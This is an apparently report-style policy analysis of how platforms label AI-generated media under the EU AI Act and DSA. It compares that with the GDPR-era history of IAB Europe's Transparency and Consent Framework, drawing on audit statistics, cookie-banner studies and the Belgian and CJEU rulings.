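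Meta's website said the detector could recognise cropped images. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, recounts that the company told Reuters the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. Both statements could be true if Meta had tested lighter cropping. The code lists cropping as an ordinary alteration but doesn't say how much of the picture must remain, so Meta and Reuters could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

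In one case, EBU Spotlight also saw Google's detector fail on a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. The code expects marks to withstand this kind of alteration too, where feasible.

### Whether platforms show what the marks contain

In October 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms use marks to label AI-generated content by publishing 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's main proponents, said many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

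Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in March 2026 as *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 photorealistic files from ten AI tools on 21 September and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. They uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads across all platforms.

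| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram's improvement is probably real, because even with only 17 files, the September result would be very unlikely if the platform still labelled 14% of AI content. But the two audits used different generators, so the table can't show how much of the change came from Instagram and how much from better marks. The samples for the other platforms are too small to infer much about the trend.

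Labelling in both audits depended heavily on which generator made the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that in March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, although Meta had used IPTC's standard metadata field. In September, TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, even though both carried Content Credentials and TikTok says it reads them.

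Two of the 17 files carried only a visible watermark, so a platform that looked for hidden marks would have found none. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). They failed to label the other 35%, even though the signals were present when the researchers uploaded the files. About seven of the 36 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

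Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could and looked for the original marks. The platforms had stripped most of them, apart from signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still read. This is good evidence for requiring a watermark as well as metadata. TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file, which would help if someone reposted the file on another platform.

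The same researchers also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among posts found with keywords such as "war" and "politician", they identified 43 deep fakes, of which 14 (33%, with a margin of error from about 20% to 47%) had a platform label. The deep fakes with available view counts, including those found with AI-related keywords, had a median of 160,000 views.

The platforms may be only partly responsible for this lower figure. Some of the 29 unlabeled videos may have come from tools that add no marks, and others may have lost their marks before upload. The controlled test measures only the platforms' failures, while the collection of public posts shows how often viewers see no label, whatever the cause.

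None of these audits measured how often platforms wrongly label real photographs, because the controlled tests used only AI-generated files. In the sample of 500, five posts carried an AI label even though the researchers had found no clear sign of AI. These posts may have been very good fakes or wrongly labelled originals. The difference matters to photographers because Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal a mistaken label (*Governance of AI-Generated Content*).

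### Which failures the law covers

A missing label can result from a failure at any of four points, and EU law treats them differently.

| Where the chain fails | Example | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | An app adds no mark to its pictures | Article 50(2) makes the app's provider responsible |
| File conversion | Saving in a new format removes the metadata | Article 50 puts no duty on ordinary conversion software, but the provider's marks must be robust where feasible |
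| Platform | The site strips the mark, or reads it and shows nothing | The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and suggests labels as one method |
| Viewer | The label is hard to find, or nobody checks the file | The provider must offer a detector with clear results, but no one has to use it |

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. The law lists prominent labels on deep fakes as a possible measure, but a platform can choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore don't treat their results as proof that any platform broke the law.

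The Commission's election guidelines under the DSA recommend that labels stay on content when people reshare it on the same platform (Sekwenz, 2026, *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*). This is only a recommendation, as is the Transparency Code's request that platforms preserve metadata.

File conversion has the weakest coverage. Indicator found that the device used for an upload affected whether the platform applied a label, presumably because phones and computers process files differently. Article 50 does not require the maker of a phone's photo software to keep the mark if the software only converts the file. The lab can be held responsible for the loss only if a feasible watermark would have survived the conversion.

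To find out who was at fault, an authority would have to test the same file at four points: as the generator produced it, after conversion, after upload and on the viewer's screen. A lab's internal benchmark will usually cover the first two. The platform controls the last two, so the authority can't tell from even an excellent score on the code's tests how many people will see a label.

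## What happened to an industry-written specification under the GDPR

An industry has already written the technical details of an EU transparency law. Under the GDPR, websites generally need visitors' consent to use their personal data for targeted advertising. In 2018 a trade body published a specification for recording that consent in a form software could read. Researchers soon found serious problems with the banners that used it, but a court did not rule on the specification until seven years after its publication.

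### Open-ended duties and little-used official tools

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 12 requires companies to inform people about the use of their personal data concisely and intelligibly, in clear and plain language. Articles 13 and 14 list what to include, such as why the company uses the data, who receives it and how long the company will keep it. They don't set a maximum length or a layout.

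Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a website stores or reads cookies that its service doesn't strictly need. These rules imply that visitors must do something to agree, but neither law specifies whether a "reject" button must appear beside the "accept" button, or how many companies one click can cover.

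Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. Companies must take "appropriate" measures that take into account the state of the art and the cost. These two qualifiers also limit the marking duty in the AI Act. By default, companies may process only the data they need for each purpose.

The GDPR includes official ways to add detail to its rules, but the results came late or not at all. The Commission can define standard icons for privacy information, but had not done so by 2024. Industry groups can submit codes of conduct to regulators, who approved the first two EU-wide codes in mid-2021, both for cloud services. Companies can also have their data processing certified, but the first European seal dates from October 2022. In 2018, none of these tools gave website owners instructions for building a consent banner.

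### From a visitor's click to an advertiser

IAB Europe, which represents the digital advertising industry, filled the gap with the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). More than 70 member companies took part in the work, which began in February 2017, according to PPC Land's *IAB Europe updates TCF consent rules for multi device fingerprinting and CTV* (2026). IAB Europe published the TCF in April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply.

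When someone opens a web page, an automated auction may offer the advertising space to many companies within a fraction of a second. Each company that wants to use the visitor's data has to know whether the visitor agreed but can't ask directly, so the specification gives it a way to find out.

The TCF gives that job to consent management platforms, companies that supply websites with cookie banners. The platform's software checks the browser for an earlier choice and shows a banner if it finds none. When the visitor makes a choice, the software encodes it in a "consent string", a line of characters that other programs can decode, and stores the string in the browser.

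In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2019), Matte, Bielova and Santos decoded a string from the French site telerama.fr. It contained the time, the consent platform's number, the five purposes the visitor had supposedly accepted, and a list of advertisers' numbers that ran up to 556. An advertiser's script on the page can request the string through a standard function. Companies that can't run a script there can receive it in a web address.

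Each advertiser is then supposed to check for its own number and the purposes it needs. Before Google shows personalised ads, its *Publisher integration with the IAB Europe TCF* requires the visitor's consent to storing information on the device, building an advertising profile and using that profile to select ads. For other purposes, Google can rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent.

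The table shows who made the main choices in version 1.1, which Matte and colleagues studied.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Format of the consent string | IAB Europe |
| Purposes that visitors can accept or refuse | IAB Europe, which defined five |
| Purposes for which a company uses data | Each company, when it registers with IAB Europe |
| How advertisers request the string | IAB Europe |
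| Where the browser stores the string | The consent platform; IAB Europe suggested a cookie |
| Whether the banner has a "reject" button or pre-ticked boxes | The consent platform and the website owner |
| Whether the string matches what the visitor did | The consent platform, under a rule from IAB Europe |
| Whether to respect the string | Each company that reads it |

IAB Europe standardised how consent is recorded but left others to design the banners that ask for it. Websites can usually charge more for personalised ads, so their owners had a financial reason to choose banners that would get most people to consent.

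Version 2.0, launched in August 2019, added more detailed purposes and a way to record objections to legitimate interest, according to IAB Europe's *TCF v2 Webinar CMPs Vendors* (2019). The framework also gained requirements for the banner and the pages behind it. IAB Europe said in its compliance report for 2024 that these were meant to follow the layered approach that EU privacy regulators recommend.

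### How banner design changed the answer

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment on banner design, which rotated different banners on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. A banner's position strongly affected whether people responded. 37.1% of visitors interacted with a banner in the bottom-left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top.

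Pre-ticked boxes had an even larger effect on consent. Utz and colleagues showed some visitors a list of purposes with every box ticked, and others the same list with the optional boxes empty. They compared their results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a consent platform. The table counts only people who accepted or declined every purpose, and shows the share who accepted.

| Source | Boxes empty | Boxes pre-ticked |
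|---|---|---|
| Experiment on the German site | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| Cookiebot's records from 2,000 websites | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

Only two of the 1,239 people accepted everything when they had to tick the boxes themselves. The experiment covered a single website, where most visitors stayed for less than ten seconds, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Cookiebot's records show the same pattern across many sites, but the website owners chose the defaults, so that comparison isn't an experiment.

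People may also have ignored the boxes and clicked whichever button closed the banner. In the survey accompanying the experiment, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a banner said they clicked because it annoyed them. If people ignored the boxes, a consent string from a pre-ticked banner mostly recorded what the website had pre-selected.

Pre-ticked boxes were nevertheless common. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) used software to examine the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019. They obtained usable data from 680 banners by the five most common consent platforms and tested the banners against three conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to agree, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes could be pre-ticked.

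Only 80 banners (11.8%) met all three. About half had no "reject all" button, 56.2% had pre-ticked options, and 32.5% treated something other than a clear choice as consent, such as scrolling or visiting the page. The true share of lawful banners was probably lower, because the test didn't cover whether the information was clear.

Clear information would have been hard to provide anyway. Banners that listed the companies involved named a median of 315. When banners also described the companies, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading. It's difficult to see how a visitor who came to read a news story could give informed consent to all of these companies.

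Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment with 40 people in the US, using a browser extension that added banners to the sites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the banner's first page raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other people, but its direction fits the German results.

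### Consent that nobody gave

Matte and colleagues checked whether the consent string stored by a banner matched the visitor's choice. In September 2019 they crawled 22,949 European websites and found 1,426 with TCF banners. On 141 of these (9.9%), the string recorded consent to at least one purpose before the visitor had made any choice.

They then examined 560 of the sites by hand and found no way to refuse on 38 of them. Of the 508 sites whose banners they could test for the other problems, 236 had pre-selected options, and 27 recorded consent to all five purposes even after the researchers refused. At least one suspected violation appeared on 304 of the 560 sites (54%). Matte and colleagues call these violations "suspected" because only a court can decide whether a practice broke the law.

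IAB Europe's policy allowed consent platforms to create a signal only after a clear affirmative action by the user. The false strings therefore broke the industry's rules and, most likely, the GDPR. But an advertiser couldn't tell a false string from a genuine one, because both used the correct format.

An optional TCF feature could spread the error to other sites, because it let consent platforms store a visitor's choice in a shared cookie that others could read. Matte and colleagues found 20 websites where this cookie recorded consent after they had refused it. Another site could then have relied on that record without asking the visitor again.

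### Seven years to a judgment

The Belgian Data Protection Authority led the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. In February 2022, the authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan for complying with the GDPR. The other EU authorities concerned endorsed the decision, and IAB Europe appealed.

Much of the dispute was about whether an organisation that writes a specification is responsible for how others use it. IAB Europe had no access to the personal data that its members processed. The Belgian appeal court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, which ruled in March 2024 in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe*.

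The Court of Justice found that a consent string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as the visitor's IP address. According to SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data*, the Court also treated IAB Europe as a "joint controller", an organisation that shares legal responsibility for how personal data is used. It did so because IAB Europe appeared to influence the recording of people's choices, though the Belgian court still had to verify this.

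On 14 May 2025, the Belgian court confirmed the fine and IAB Europe's joint responsibility for handling people's preferences within the TCF. The provisions infringed included Articles 12 to 14 on information and Article 25 on data protection by design and by default, according to DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025). But the court rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for what companies later did with the data in advertising auctions.

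IAB Europe's opponents describe the outcome differently. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) says the court annulled the 2022 decision for procedural reasons but endorsed its reasoning. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, say in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court annulled only three points and corrected two of them itself. Either way, the findings of infringement and the fine stood.

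| Event | Date | Time since the TCF's publication |
|---|---|---|
| IAB Europe publishes the TCF | April 2018 | – |
| Version 2.0 | August 2019 | 1 year 4 months |
| Belgian authority finds infringements | February 2022 | 3 years 10 months |
| Version 2.2 | May 2023 | 5 years 1 month |
| Court of Justice ruling | March 2024 | 5 years 11 months |
| Belgian court confirms the infringements | May 2025 | 7 years 1 month |
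| Same court annuls approval of the compliance plan | January 2026 | 7 years 9 months |

The 2025 judgment covered only version 2.0, as Lewis Silkin's *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB for GDPR violations* (2025) points out. The industry had replaced that version two years earlier with version 2.2, which stopped companies from relying on legitimate interest to personalise ads and made consent easier to withdraw. Version 2.2 came out four months after the authority approved IAB Europe's compliance plan, so regulatory pressure probably contributed to the changes well before the litigation ended.

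In January 2026 the Belgian court annulled the authority's approval of the plan, partly because some measures went beyond IAB Europe's responsibility. IAB Europe (2026) welcomed the ruling as "an opportunity for a reset". The authority must now make a new decision with a narrower scope.

Meanwhile, the TCF has grown. Matte and colleagues counted 550 registered advertisers and 117 consent platforms in October 2019. PPC Land reports that there were 953 advertisers and 181 consent platforms by the end of 2025. IAB Europe also opened 587 enforcement procedures against advertisers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024.

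Version 2.3, mandatory since 1 March 2026, requires every string to list the companies that the banner disclosed to the visitor. Google said it would show only limited ads, or none, where a website's string didn't comply. For a website that depends on advertising, losing that income is a more immediate threat than a fine against a trade body.

In May 2026 IAB Europe also published new rules for the banners. They require standard explanations of certain technical features and prohibit showing these features beside switches that visitors can't turn off. Consent platforms had until mid-October to comply on websites and have until mid-February 2027 for apps. Such details are still changing more than eight years after the GDPR began to apply.

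### What improved the banners

Banners improved while the case was in progress. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout September 2018 to September 2024, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

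Dimova and colleagues attribute most of this to website owners. Sites that designed their own banners improved at about the same time as sites that bought them. In 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot had a "reject" option, compared with 13% of sites using a free tool called Cookies Consent and 27% of sites without a detected consent platform. If the platforms had required their customers to use lawful banners, the figures for Cookiebot and Cookies Consent would have been close to 100%.

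Enforcement against well-known companies seems to have helped. On 31 December 2021 the French authority, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for not offering a "reject" button beside the "accept" button. Dimova and colleagues found that 16% more French sites had a "reject" option by March 2022, and another 22% by September. They saw no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020.

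Complaints also had an effect. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb challenged 500 websites that used the consent platform OneTrust, and 42% had fixed the problems by August. Banners tended to be better in countries with official guidance and in those with more enforcement cases. These correlations cover only 23 countries and can't rule out other causes, such as stronger public concern about privacy.

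The study has other limits. The archived copies missed nearly half the banners the researchers found by hand. One of the researchers works at CNIL, and the results reflect well on its enforcement. The test also counted a "reject" option at any level of the banner, so even the 30.66% includes sites where refusing took more clicks than accepting.

Researchers' findings did influence later legislation. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier studies, notes that the Digital Services Act restricts manipulative designs, although evidence on manipulative banners didn't lead to GDPR reform. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that on 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which also covers manipulative design.

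### A signal from the browser

A more radical solution would let people state their choice once instead of on every website. In November 2025 the Commission proposed this as Article 88b of the GDPR, in a Digital Omnibus on data law that is separate from the AI amendment adopted in July 2026. Browsers would send the choice as a machine-readable signal, which websites would have to respect. European standards bodies would write the technical standards, and websites that followed them would be presumed to comply. Media services would be exempt.

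Article 88b was still a proposal in June 2026, when Dimova and colleagues supported the idea. They argued that a legally binding signal would give people more control and make enforcement easier.

Earlier browser signals failed without such a duty. Nouwens and colleagues describe P3P, a format for machine-readable privacy policies that Microsoft built into its browsers. It never spread widely, partly because website owners found it too complex and browser makers faced no legal pressure to adopt it. Utz and colleagues note that websites didn't respect Do Not Track, a later signal for refusing tracking.

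A binding signal would make the browser's default setting very important. If nearly everyone leaves the boxes on a consent banner unchanged, many people will presumably leave the browser's setting unchanged too. A default of refusal could sharply reduce consent across the web, while a default of acceptance would repeat the problem of pre-ticked boxes on a larger scale.

### How companies give vague laws their meaning

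The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed an explanation for cases like the TCF by studying American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't define it precisely. Employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and special offices. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these measures as signs of compliance, and the measures spread whether or not they reduced discrimination.

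Judges then increasingly accepted such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", in which organisations help determine the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

The early history of the TCF fits this account well. Advertisers treated a correctly formatted string as consent, even though many banners made refusal difficult and some strings recorded a choice that nobody had made. The account's last step doesn't fit, because the Belgian authority and the courts refused to accept industry practice as compliance. By then, however, the industry's interpretation had governed most people's experience for years.

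Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favourable view of open-ended rules in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the US, Germany, France, Spain and the UK. In the US and Germany, these officers often had real influence over products and strategy. In countries where the law emphasised detailed procedures, companies were more likely to treat privacy as paperwork.

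They argued that when a company has vague duties and can't follow a checklist, it may have to hire people who understand the purpose of the law. In the US, for example, the Federal Trade Commission enforced a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, and companies needed experts to anticipate what it would object to.

They deliberately interviewed people whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and did so before the GDPR, so their evidence shows what capable companies can achieve rather than what most companies do. Their argument is compatible with Edelman's because they found that openness worked best alongside active regulators and a strong profession.

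The history of cookie banners supports that condition. Consent platforms had plenty of expertise, but their customers were websites that often wanted more people to accept cookies. Banners improved most clearly when a regulator or campaign group gave those websites a reason to want something else.

### Where the comparison with AI marking holds

Consent strings and C2PA Content Credentials are both machine-readable records that one company writes and many others read, and both can be correctly formed but false. Matte and colleagues found that some consent strings carried the wrong consent management platform's ID. C2PA improves on the early TCF by adding a signature that shows which key signed the record.

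Both specifications also leave much of what people see to other companies. IAB Europe at first left banners to websites and consent platforms, and C2PA lets social media companies decide whether to display a label. Checking that a file has the right format therefore reveals little about what people saw.

AI labs have a less direct financial incentive to weaken marking than websites had to collect consent. A website could earn more each time a visitor clicked "accept". A lab isn't paid for each missing mark, though some customers dislike watermarks, which gives labs a reason to make them weak or optional. Anthropic even marks translations that the Commission exempts, whereas few websites asked for less consent than they could get.

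The Commission assessed the Transparency Code before the marking duty applied, whereas no authority had approved the TCF before companies started using it. Labs are therefore less likely to learn years later that their whole approach was unlawful. But the assessment didn't cover C2PA's specification or any lab's watermark, so a dispute over a particular technique could still take years to resolve.

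Such a dispute might be harder to bring against C2PA itself. The courts could hold IAB Europe responsible because it influenced how others handled personal data. C2PA doesn't develop or use an AI system just by publishing a specification, so the AI Act gives it no obvious duty to mark content. An authority would probably have to act against the labs that rely on the specification. The AI Office could at least act against the largest labs itself, without waiting for the authority of the country where a trade body is based.

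Outside researchers may find failures in AI text marking harder to detect than failures in the TCF. The TCF's open format let Matte and colleagues decode consent strings 17 months after its publication, more than two years before the Belgian authority's decision. Anyone can inspect a Content Credential, and journalists have tested public detectors for image watermarks. But only approved organisations can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's text detectors. If either company's text watermark stopped working in ordinary use, the public might not find out until the company or an approved organisation reported it.
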